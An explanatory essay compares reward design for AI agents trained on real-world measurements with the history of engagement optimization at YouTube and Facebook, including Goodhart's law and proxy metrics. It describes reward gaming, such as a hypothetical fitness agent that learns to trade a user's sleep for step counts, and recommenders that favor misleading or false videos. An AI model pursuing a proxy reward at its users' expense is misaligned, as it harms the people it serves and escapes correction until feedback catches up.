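# What engagement optimization in recommender systems predicts for AI agents rewarded by real-world measurements

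## What is a grounded-signal reward, and how do recommender systems already use one?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items (videos, posts, products) that each user of a website or app sees. Recommender systems produce YouTube's homepage, Facebook's feed and the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter. Since about 2011, the companies that run them have trained them to maximize quantities they can measure, such as clicks, minutes watched, comments and return visits. These quantities stand in for whether people got anything of value, which is much harder to measure. The companies have revised them repeatedly when the results were disappointing.

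In April 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposed a similar design for AI in general. Silver and Sutton are known for their work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error. They argued that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, should learn from rewards that come from measurements of the world. Their examples include likes, visits, sales and profit, and they would let user feedback adjust the reward over time. Large platforms already train recommender systems on similar measurements and adjust the rewards in a similar way, so their history is evidence about how the design behaves.

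### Rewards measured in the world

In reinforcement learning the software, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. An agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training usually looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Because the total runs over many steps, an agent can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The procedure works the same way whatever the number stands for, so a great deal depends on where the reward comes from.

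A chess program has an obvious reward, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most of what language models do has no such score, so their developers have relied heavily on human judgment. A rater scores the model's answer or picks the better of two. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the rater decides before anyone has seen what the answer leads to. They object that it limits how well an agent can perform. If the agent finds a strategy that the rater does not appreciate, the rater marks it down and the agent unlearns it.

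Silver and Sutton would replace human prejudgement with grounded signals. A grounded signal is a quantity that someone measures in the world after an action, and a grounded-signal reward is computed from such quantities. A health assistant might earn its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply grounded signals. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty has supplied one, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it has prejudged it. By this definition a like under a video is grounded, since the user gives it after the platform has shown the video. Likes are on Silver and Sutton's list of more than twenty candidate signals, along with cost, productivity, income, energy consumption and pain.

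Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent that optimizes one fixed signal would make a poor assistant, because users could not steer it toward their own goals. They suggest using a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) to compute a single reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use their Spanish exam marks. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and those reports would be used to fine-tune the network.

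Silver and Sutton conclude from this that people can often correct a misaligned reward gradually, through trial and error. Their example is an agent that maximizes paperclip production, a well-known thought experiment in which the agent consumes all of the Earth's resources. With an adaptable reward, they argue, signs of human concern would change the agent's reward long before then. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another after seeing someone game them, and add that, as with people, nothing guarantees perfect alignment. This kind of correction works only if users notice the problem, their feedback registers it, and the reward changes in time. Critics doubt that the change would come in time for very capable agents.

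### Two loops

Silver and Sutton describe their scheme as a bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the goal at the top and grounded signals as the goal underneath. They give no formula. The simplest one that fits is a weighted sum,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a grounded signal and each w is the weight it carries. (A neural network could combine the signals in more complicated ways.) The inner loop holds the weights fixed and trains the agent to maximize r. The outer loop changes the weights so that the agent which comes out of the inner loop earns better feedback. If π(w) is the policy that the inner loop produces under weights w, and F is the feedback that users give to a policy, then the outer loop looks for the w that makes F(π(w)) as large as possible.

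Suppose a fitness agent's reward is r = 2 × (hours slept) + 1 × (thousands of steps). Getting its user to walk 12,000 steps a day instead of 8,000 adds 4 points. If the user sleeps an hour less to fit in the extra walk, the lost sleep subtracts only 2, so the agent learns to push for walks at dawn. The user gets tired and reports low satisfaction. The outer loop then raises the weight on sleep from 2 to 5. Giving up an hour of sleep for 4,000 more steps now lowers the reward by 1 point, and with further training the agent stops suggesting it.

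The loop that learns from measurements gets far more data than the loop that learns from user feedback. A wearable device can deliver a heart rate every few seconds, while a user may rate the agent once a week. Silver and Sutton count this as an advantage, since a little human data can direct a lot of automatic learning. The drawback is that the agent keeps maximizing the old reward until somebody's feedback changes it. Silver and Sutton also note that user feedback can be seen as the agent's only real reward, with the weighted signals as a means of earning it. On that view, the outcome can be no better than the feedback.

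### How a ranking system builds a feed

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to examine closely every time someone opens the app. Large video platforms therefore select videos in stages. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages for YouTube and similar services.

The system begins with candidate selection, a quick, rough search that cuts the whole collection to a short list. The documentation that X released with its code in May 2026 describes taking candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search over everyone else's posts. In that search, a model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers of the same length, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a lightweight model that picks roughly 10 to 100 reels, Facebook's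 short videos.

A larger model then predicts how this user would react to each candidate. Meta predicts how long the user will watch, whether they will finish the video, like it, hide it, or ask to see less of the same, and whether they will go on to watch other reels. X's model predicts fifteen actions for each post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a block and a report. These models learn from records of past behavior, which are biased because users could only react to what an earlier version of the system showed them. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) identifies that bias as one of the two main difficulties in building such a model for a large video site, along with competition between the objectives.

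The system next needs one number per item in order to sort them. The value model is the formula that supplies it, usually as a weighted sum. X's reads

final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

where P(action) is the predicted probability of an action and Σ means that the system adds up the products for all the actions. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so an item likely to provoke them drops down the list. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote a formula of the same shape from leaked TikTok documents, which adds up weighted predictions of a like, a comment, a play and the playing time. A last stage adjusts the order for other purposes. X, for instance, lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author.

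The value model is the weighted-sum reward from the previous section, but it uses predicted signals because the system has to choose items before the user reacts. Sorting items by this sum therefore ranks them by the reward the platform expects from showing each one.

The weights have large effects. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports one interpretation of the figures Twitter published in 2023. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Under that interpretation, a 1 percent chance of a reply raised a post's score as much as a 54 percent chance of a like.

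Weights can also differ from person to person. In 2021, Cristos Goodrow explained that if a YouTube user shares every video, even ones they rate one or two stars, the recommendation system gives that user's shares little weight. Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land that the weighting also changes over time for the same person, and that watch time may matter more on a television while a like may carry more information on a phone (*Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*). This is similar to Silver and Sutton's network, which also combines signals differently for each user, except that YouTube infers the right combination from behavior, while a user of their network would state a goal.

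A plain weighted sum has a blind spot, since it scores each item as if nothing followed from it. Wu and colleagues replaced YouTube's with a small neural network that they trained by reinforcement learning. The network estimates, for each video, the probability p that the user clicks on it when they reach it in the list and the probability q that they give up on the list at that point. It also estimates the lift L, which is how much more reward the platform can expect in future if the user clicks than if the user gives up. The system sorts by

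p ÷ (p + q) × L.

The reward measures user satisfaction with the videos watched, and other objectives enter through weights. In live tests on YouTube, the first version beat the old formula by 0.21 percent on the main long-term satisfaction metric, and adding q brought a further 0.66 percent. The gains are small, but the system is full reinforcement learning running on one of the world's largest platforms.

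### Predicting survey answers

Almost everything in these formulas is engagement, meaning a user's action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Platforms also use item-level surveys, which ask a user one question about one item, such as whether a video was worth their time. The answers carry information that clicks do not, but very few users see the question. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) notes that behavioral data is dense, that questionnaire answers are sparse but of high quality, and that the ranking has to use both.

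The usual solution is a second model that predicts how people would have answered a survey. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one. Each day the system picks a random portion of viewing sessions and asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video matches their interests. Staff weight the answers to correct for some kinds of people responding more often than others, and reduce each answer to a yes or a no. They then train a small model whose main inputs are the predictions that the big ranking model already makes. The small model learns which patterns of predicted watching, liking and skipping go with a yes. It can then estimate the probability of satisfaction for any user and any video, including the great majority of cases where nobody was asked. The final value formula includes that probability, modestly boosting videos with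 a high one and lowering those with a low one.

YouTube similarly asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time". A model trained on these ratings estimates the ratings viewers don't give, and YouTube keeps some real ratings out of the training data to check the model's estimates.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which used such surveys. They see no difference in principle between predicting a survey answer and predicting a like, although the survey models are only modestly accurate. They do see an advantage in surveying users at random. A small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, so engagement data over-represents those users. People with something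 to promote can also manufacture engagement, whereas a survey that appears at random is harder to flood with responses.

### An example with three videos

Suppose a platform must choose which of three videos to rank first for a user. The first three columns below show its models' estimates (the numbers are invented). We assume that the chance of a high rating does not depend on how long the user watches. Multiplying across each row gives the expected minutes of watching, and then the expected minutes of valued watching.

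| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched if clicked | Chance of a high rating | Expected minutes | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.06 | 8 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.288 |
| C | 0.08 | 10 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.240 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first. A might have an enticing title but little substance, since people who open it leave after a minute. Ranking by watch time puts C first, which people watch for ten minutes although seven in ten of them would not rate it highly. Ranking by valued watch time puts B first. YouTube adopted these three metrics in the same order.

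B's lead over C depends on the estimate that 30 percent of viewers would rate C highly. If the true figure were above 36 percent, C would come first on valued watch time as well, and an error of that size is easy to make when most of the ratings are predictions. Adding valued watch time to a formula that already contains watch time may also leave the ranking unchanged. If the score is a × (expected minutes) + b × (expected valued minutes), B overtakes C only when b is more than about 6.7 times a. With any smaller ratio, the platform can truthfully say that it takes satisfaction into account even though these videos are ranked as before.

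### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All three metrics in the example are proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want. It can work well for years as long as people only observe it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people make it a target.

In a recommender system this can happen without anybody trying to cheat. The system searches an enormous collection for the videos with the highest predicted clicks, and many of those at the top, like video A, will be there because of features that attract clicks without making the video more valuable. This can happen even though the videos people click on may well be better, on average, than those they ignore. The people who make the videos can also learn what the formula rewards and supply it directly,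 for instance with a misleading title.

Milli and colleagues put both effects into a small mathematical model. Two producers compete for one user's attention, and the platform predicts several behaviors for each producer's item. The prediction for any one behavior is

y = v + b + ξ + e

where v is the item's true value to the user, b is the user's tendency to perform that behavior on that item regardless of value, ξ is random error in the prediction, and e is the producer's effort to provoke the behavior. A behavior is value-faithful to the degree that users perform it more on the better item than on the worse one. A like is more value-faithful than a click, because people click on good and bad items alike.

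When e is zero, the weights that serve the user best are proportional to each behavior's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction error. If a high rating has a faithfulness of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.6, and a click has 0.2 and 0.05, the ratios are 1 and 4. The click should then get four times the weight of the rating, even though it is only a third as faithful. This gives platforms a good reason to keep using crude signals. Milli and colleagues note that Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because it had much more data on watching.

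When both producers are free to manipulate, they put in the same effort at equilibrium and their efforts cancel out. The user sees the same ranking as before, and the producers have spent effort for no gain. This result is milder than Goodhart's law suggests because the model assumes that v is fixed. A producer can add a misleading title to a video but cannot decide to make worse videos because misleading titles are rewarded. Where a formula changes what people produce, the harm to users can be larger than the model predicts.

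### Four levels at which a company can maximize a metric

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the claim that a platform "maximizes engagement." Following one change through a company helps tell them apart.

An engineer wants to raise the weight on predicted comments in the ranking formula, the lowest level, where the quantities are predictions about one user and one item. To get approval, the engineer runs a launch test. For a week or two, a random group of users gets the new formula, and staff compare the group's clicks, its impressions (the number of items it sees) and the quality of what it sees with those of other users. The engineer's team also has its own goal, typically for the next six to twelve months. The company measures progress toward that goal against a holdout, a random group of users who receive none of the team's new features, for instance by checking whether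 the holdout has fewer daily active users. The company also has higher-level goals of its own, such as total daily users, revenue, or a low share of views going to content that breaks the rules.

The metrics at these levels can differ. A company can rank items by predicted engagement even though its real aim is retention, meaning how often people choose to come back. YouTube gives its recommendation system two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. Neither goal can go directly into a ranking formula, so someone has to choose measurable quantities to represent them.

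Even a company that knows exactly what it wants has trouble translating that goal into weights. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often try to estimate which weights would produce the most long-run retention, but they have no agreed method. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each has to be large and long, so a company can try only a small part of all possible combinations. Records of past behavior give more precise estimates, but these are probably biased. For example, people who comment a lot may also come back a lot for unrelated reasons, and a formula built on that correlation would promote comments without increasing retention.

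### How the two designs correspond

Most parts of Silver and Sutton's proposal have a counterpart in a working platform.

| Silver and Sutton's proposal | Recommender system |
|---|---|
| The agent's action | A ranked list of items for one user |
| Grounded signals | Clicks, minutes watched, likes, comments, hides, reports |
| Network that combines signals into a reward | Value model |
| Inner loop | Training of prediction models and ranking functions on users' reactions |
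| User feedback | Surveys, and controls such as "not interested" |
| Outer loop | Staff who change the weights after tests, sometimes with automated search |

Some papers on recommender systems even use the notation of reinforcement learning. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video platform where an agent learns to maximize a reward. The reward for showing a video is a weighted sum of the user's reactions, including playing time, likes, shares and comments.

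User feedback fits the comparison less neatly because platforms use surveys in both loops. In the proposal, user feedback belongs to the outer loop, where it is used to evaluate the reward. Platforms use surveys this way when staff compare satisfaction scores between a test group and a holdout. But once a platform uses a model to predict survey answers and adds those predictions to its value model, they become another signal in the inner loop. The system maximizes them like the others, so Goodhart's law applies to them too.

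The largest difference is who runs the outer loop. Silver and Sutton imagine a reward that adapts to each user's feedback more or less automatically. Milli and colleagues report that platform employees usually choose the weights, guided by test results, surveys and their own judgment. According to KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking* (2020), LinkedIn's machine learning engineers balanced the feed's objectives by hand before the company automated the job. Milli and colleagues see some sense in the manual approach, because simple weights are easy to interpret and people may be better than current automated methods at predicting how producers will respond.

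Where companies have automated the outer loop, they have often given it a different goal. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that sets the ranking weights at each request to shorten the time until the user next opens the app. This goal is measured from behavior, without asking users whether their time was well spent. In the 2022 short-video system, staff set the reward weights by analyzing statistically how each reaction related to the time users later spent in the app. A user's one-star rating can affect what comes next through the model that predicts ratings, but staff still decide how much ratings count against clicks and minutes, and they also have to meet the company's goals for daily users and revenue.

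## What happened when YouTube moved from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys?

YouTube has changed what its recommendation system maximizes several times since 2011. Each change fixed a fault in the previous objective, and the faults became harder to find. YouTube could find the fault in clicks from viewing records, but it had to ask viewers how they felt to find the fault in watch time, and it had to consult people other than the viewers to deal with videos that made false claims. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the company, much of it from Cristos Goodrow, who took over search and recommendations in 2011 and later became vice president of engineering. The effects in this table are YouTube's own figures.

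| When | Problem | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Misleading titles and thumbnails collected clicks | Ranking by watch time | Views fell 20 percent in a day, watch time rose |
| 2015 | Sensational videos reached homepages | Demotion of tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell, then recovered (accounts differ) |
| 2015–2016 | People spent time on videos they did not value | Viewers' ratings added to the ranking | No figure in YouTube's 2021 history |
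| 2019 | Some viewers were satisfied with false videos | Demotion of "borderline" videos, using human raters | 70 percent less US watch time from one source of views |

### Clicks

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by overall popularity, and few people watched what it recommended. In 2011 the company launched a machine-learning system to maximize views, and views went up a lot. Goodrow told Shubhi Tandon in an interview for Businessworld that the team was very happy, since views were what it was trying to increase.

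Staff found the problem when they looked at individual sessions, meaning everything one person watches in a visit. Some sessions with many views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In one, a person searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video whose thumbnail (the still image that advertises a video) made it look like footage of the fight, but the video showed somebody talking about it. The person gave up within a minute, tried another, and clicked on four videos before reaching the real footage. The system counted every failed attempt as a success. If the person had found the match immediately, YouTube would have recorded only one view, so maximizing views rewarded making the match harder to find.

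Uploaders made misleading thumbnails because they drew clicks, and the system recommended the videos for the same reason. These are the two usual causes of the failure Goodhart's law describes. Total views could not have revealed the problem, because they were rising.

### Watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time." A six-month argument followed, which he and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, describe in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*. Goodrow gave the example of a user who searches for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is very funny, but viewers may finish it without having learned how. Engineers from Google Search, whose job was to send people to the right page quickly, would have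 ranked the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one first. He argued that viewers are by definition happier watching seven minutes of the long video, or even two, than all of the short one.

The argument relied on the words "by definition" where it needed evidence. Measured by watch time, a person who gives up on the long video after two minutes without learning the knot counts twice as much as a person who learns it from the short video in one. The search engineers had therefore identified the main weakness of watch time before YouTube adopted it. Goodrow replied that YouTube existed to keep people engaged, and that anyone who only wanted to learn the knot could still pick the short video.

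He also argued, more convincingly, that people have limited time and are unlikely to give much of it to something worthless. A misleading title can get people to click, but it seldom keeps them watching for ten minutes. Watch time is more value-faithful than clicks, in the previous section's sense, though it is far from perfect.

YouTube made the switch on March 15, 2012, and views fell by about 20 percent in one day. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising significantly. By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Goodrow told Tandon that most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails also started to disappear. Cunningham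 and colleagues say the change also increased long-term retention, but the 2021 YouTube company history they cite for this mentions only the fall in views.

The rise in watch time is weak evidence that viewers were better off, since views had also risen when YouTube maximized views. The steady number of visitors and the decline of misleading videos are more informative, because neither was the target. YouTube nevertheless told creators in 2012 that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers. It also explained that the system now favored videos that increased the time a person would then spend on YouTube, counting later videos as well as the recommended one.

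Switching to watch time cost YouTube money at first, because it showed ads only before videos and viewers started fewer videos. Over a longer period, YouTube had a financial incentive to increase watch time, since people who stay longer see more ads. The company could therefore defend watch time as good for viewers, and the measure also suited its business.

Some creators lost much of their income. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow describes as misleading, and would now have to go back to work. Others shortened their videos, hoping that viewers would watch a larger share of each, or lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both, explaining that a short video got no credit merely for being watched to the end and that a padded one could lose its audience.

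Creators still argue about video length. In September 2026 YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that people who watch on televisions want longer videos and that the recommender responds to that preference. PPC Land, which reported the interview, points out that it offers no data to decide between this explanation and the suspicion that YouTube promotes long videos for its own reasons. The two are hard to separate anyway, because a system that learns from watch time will recommend long videos to people who sit through them, and creators who notice will make more of them.

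### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, eight months after the switch, YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. Wojcicki and Goodrow write that staff measured the effect of everything they did on watch time. When a change threatened to slow its growth, they estimated by how much and got agreement before going ahead. Goodrow's name appeared beside the target at every weekly staff meeting, and he had promised to resign if the company missed it. In 2016 his engineers were looking for improvements as small as 0.2 percent and found about 150 of them. If each had added exactly 0.2 percent, together they would have raised watch time by about 35 percent.

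YouTube reached a billion hours of daily watch time in the fall of 2016. Goodrow (2017) announced the milestone the following February in *You know what's cool?* and still presented time spent watching as a better guide than view counts to whether a viewer really enjoyed a video.

By then watch time was the company's main goal, a test for every new feature and a central part of the ranking. Goodrow believes that YouTube would have missed the target if Wojcicki had added other goals of equal priority. But focusing on one goal also left staff with fewer other measures to check watch time against. Wojcicki compares the target to a religion and writes that she feared it could do harm if nobody managed it properly. She also points out that total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each spends. A company can raise it by attracting new viewers or by getting the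 same people to watch longer. YouTube's research found more room for growth in attracting new viewers than in persuading teenage boys to watch twice as much, although the company was having more success at increasing time per viewer.

The target came up again in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over whether YouTube and Meta had deliberately designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use among young people. According to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyer showed Goodrow internal documents that prioritized engagement. Goodrow testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and that its purpose is to give people the most value. In March the jury found both companies negligent, and YouTube said it planned to appeal, according to The Daily's *'The Interview': What Is YouTube's Dominance Doing to Us?* (2026). As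 a description of 2012 to 2016, Goodrow's testimony is hard to reconcile with his own chapter in Doerr's book, although the company did make exceptions to the target and measured the effect of one.

### Tabloid-style videos

In 2015 YouTube's staff noticed tabloid-style videos on people's homepages. Wojcicki and Goodrow cite one called "World's Worst Parents," with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. The company stopped recommending these videos and tracked the effect on watch time.

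Goodrow has given two accounts of the result. In Wojcicki and Goodrow's chapter in Doerr's book, watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and then increased. In the 2021 history from YouTube, watch time rose 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. The second account includes no early loss. Cunningham and colleagues repeat the chapter's version and add that the comparison was with a holdout group, but they cite no separate data.

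Both accounts could be true of the same experiment. If the 2021 figure is an average over eleven weeks and watch time was down by 0.5 percent throughout the first three, the other eight weeks would need an average gain of about 0.9 percent. Alternatively, somebody may have misremembered the sign or the date of a single figure. Neither account gives a margin of error, which matters for an effect this small.

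If the early loss was real, a typical launch test of one or two weeks would probably have ended while the change still looked harmful. YouTube's staff kept the change because they thought it was better for viewers. An automated outer loop that judged each change by two weeks of watch time would have reversed it. Silver and Sutton's scheme would also have to settle how long to wait before deciding whether a new reward is better than the old one.

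Goodrow attributes the recovery to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. That is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it.

### Star ratings and valued watch time

The tabloid demotion depended on staff noticing a bad category and deciding to act. With surveys, the company could look for unsatisfying videos of any kind.

YouTube has said less about how it discovered the general fault in watch time than about the boxing match. In the 2021 history, Goodrow recalls staying up late to watch random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. In the interview that PPC Land reported, Beaupré describes a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. In both cases the system records a long, apparently successful viewing. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports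 a different complaint from people inside and outside the company, who thought the emphasis on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

The sources also give different dates for the shift to satisfaction. Wojcicki writes that YouTube began to include satisfaction in its recommendations as early as 2015, while a spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company changed the algorithm in 2016 to focus on it. By either date, watch time had been the main objective for at least about three years, compared with about one year for clicks after the 2011 launch.

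YouTube measures satisfaction by valued watch time, described in the previous section. The survey behind it also asks viewers to explain their ratings. Viewers who give one or two stars explain what was wrong, and those who give four or five might say the video was inspirational or meaningful.

YouTube checks the model that predicts these ratings against survey answers it held back from training. If viewers gave 300 videos in the test set four or five stars and the model predicted high ratings for 600, it would be predicting high ratings too often. This test can check predictions only for people who answered the survey. If people who ignore surveys tend to like different things, the model could pass and still be wrong about most viewers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google, addresses this problem.

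*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in more detail. Most of the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they ran their tests on a large platform that they do not name. About 2 percent of people shown a survey there answered it, so the platform had only one rating for every few thousand records of engagement.

They first checked whether ratings added any information to behavioral data. Using more than two million rated viewings or readings, they compared each rating with the share of the item that the person had completed. People who gave higher ratings had typically completed more. But people who had completed the same share often gave very different ratings, and a system that looked only at completion would have missed those differences.

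Christakopoulou and colleagues then built a neural network with two outputs, one that chooses items to recommend and one that predicts the rating a user would give an item. The rating output uses descriptions of users and items that the network has learned from engagement data, which is much more plentiful than ratings. The training procedure keeps the rating task from changing these descriptions. For each item a user has consumed, the system combines the predicted rating with measured engagement into one reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the recommendation output to increase that reward.

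In live tests, this system replaced one that learned from engagement alone. Satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased, both by statistically significant amounts. Likes also rose, while dislikes and dismissals fell, although none of these was an explicit target. If the system had merely found items that the rating model overrated, there would have been little reason to expect likes to rise along with the predicted ratings.

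### Satisfied viewers of false videos

Satisfaction surveys cannot correct for faults that viewers do not mind. In the 2021 history, Goodrow gives the example of a person who reports being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. If that rating is sincere and the model predicts it correctly, valued watch time would favor another flat-earth video for that person.

Bergen and Shaw describe the same difficulty with political channels. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told them that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Most people who rate a channel's videos chose to watch them. Dislikes can also be misleading. In December 2018, many users disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest its policies for creators.

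A personalized system can recommend false and extreme videos even if, as YouTube argues, they are unpopular overall. YouTube reports that surveys found these videos satisfying to only a very small portion of viewers, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. But suppose 2 percent of viewers would give a flat-earth video five stars and everyone else would give it one. The average rating would be terrible, yet a good rating model would identify the 2 percent and recommend the video to them, and better predictions of satisfaction would make this problem worse.

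YouTube responded by also using judgments from people other than its viewers. From 2017 it prioritized sources it considered authoritative in news searches and watch-next recommendations. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules but don't, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, describes how it identifies borderline videos. Up to nine outside evaluators use public guidelines to assess whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and medical doctors assess videos about treatments. YouTube trains models on their combined judgments and uses the models to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The ranking system demotes any video the models classify as borderline.

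The method resembles the survey system in that a model extends a few human judgments to all other videos, but the judgments come from evaluators instead of viewers. An evaluator who marks a video down has not measured its effect on viewers. Silver and Sutton would call this human prejudgement, which their proposal was meant to avoid. YouTube had years of data on what people clicked, watched and rated, but it still brought prejudgement back because those signals did not show whether a video was true.

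By the end of 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes of this kind. It reported that US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to had dropped by an average of 70 percent. YouTube compared September 17 to October 14 with January, when the changes began. It had no control group, so changes in the news or in what people uploaded could have affected the result. And if YouTube counted borderline videos with the same models that demoted them, any video the models missed would be missing from both the January and the autumn figures.

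The figure also covers only recommendations of videos from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. People could still reach borderline videos through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. If those recommendations had accounted for 40 of every 100 hours watched (an invented number), a 70 percent cut would remove 28 hours and leave 72. In 2021 YouTube reported that borderline videos got most of their views from other sources. A later section covers independent audits of whether the recommendations had been leading people to extreme content in the first place.

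By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotions to every country where it operates. It also set a goal of keeping borderline videos from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5 percent of views. Half a percent of a billion hours a day would be five million hours.

The fix was also in YouTube's financial interest. YouTube earns little from borderline videos because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them, and it had faced advertiser boycotts since March 2017. It acknowledges that such videos concern advertisers, the press and policymakers. So at least some of the pressure to change the objective came from people other than the satisfied viewers. We can't tell from this episode what YouTube would have done about false videos that advertisers were happy to support.

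### The search for "quality watch time"

Meanwhile YouTube was looking for a broader measure of success. Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019, citing people familiar with the company's plans, that it had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time," was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. Both influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations.

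YouTube had not yet decided how to define quality, and it declined to comment on the new metrics or to say whether it had abandoned watch time. Part of the difficulty was technical. Reza Zadeh, who ran a video-analysis company, told Bergen and Shaw that software of the time could find every video about the moon landing but had trouble identifying the ones that denied it had happened. People also disagree about what makes a video constructive. It is unclear whether quality watch time became the valued watch time of the 2021 history or was a separate measure. The names suggest different things, because a five-star rating shows that the viewer valued a video, but a company that wants to reward constructive videos needs some further standard.

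### What YouTube says in 2026

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told The Daily in March 2026 that the company now measures itself by whether viewers are satisfied. When the interviewer asked whether YouTube was displacing more ambitious television, he replied that it would be presumptuous for the company to judge what is high or low quality. He was talking about taste, but YouTube still relies on other people to judge accuracy. Outside evaluators help to train and assess its recommendation system, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*.

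YouTube still uses the older signals alongside satisfaction. Its help page lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and two kinds of negative feedback as primary signals, along with surveys, which YouTube says help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time." Beaupré said in September that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own. He described the objective as long-term value to the user, which YouTube judges by whether people come back to the platform and feel they got value from it.

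He also gave an example of surveys and engagement conflicting. Viewers tell YouTube in surveys that it recommends the same videos too often, so the company ran an experiment that stopped recommending a video to a person after it had been recommended eight times. But people sometimes click on a later recommendation, and a cap would lose those views. PPC Land notes that Beaupré did not give the result. YouTube also changed how viewers give feedback in June 2026, when it replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, with a heart.

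YouTube has not published how much weight it gives predicted ratings, and Beaupré says the weighting is not fixed. The three-video example in the previous section showed that too small a weight can leave the ranking unchanged. Without the weights or experimental results, outsiders cannot tell how often a high predicted rating moves a video above one that people would watch for longer.

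## What happened when Facebook made "meaningful social interactions" its objective?

YouTube tried to better measure what viewers valued by asking them to rate videos, while Facebook measured how people responded to one another. In January 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the app, by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). MSI is a points total for comments, reactions, shares and similar actions. By the end of that year, Facebook's own staff were warning that MSI rewarded outrage, and one of the fixes did not reach all users until July 2022.

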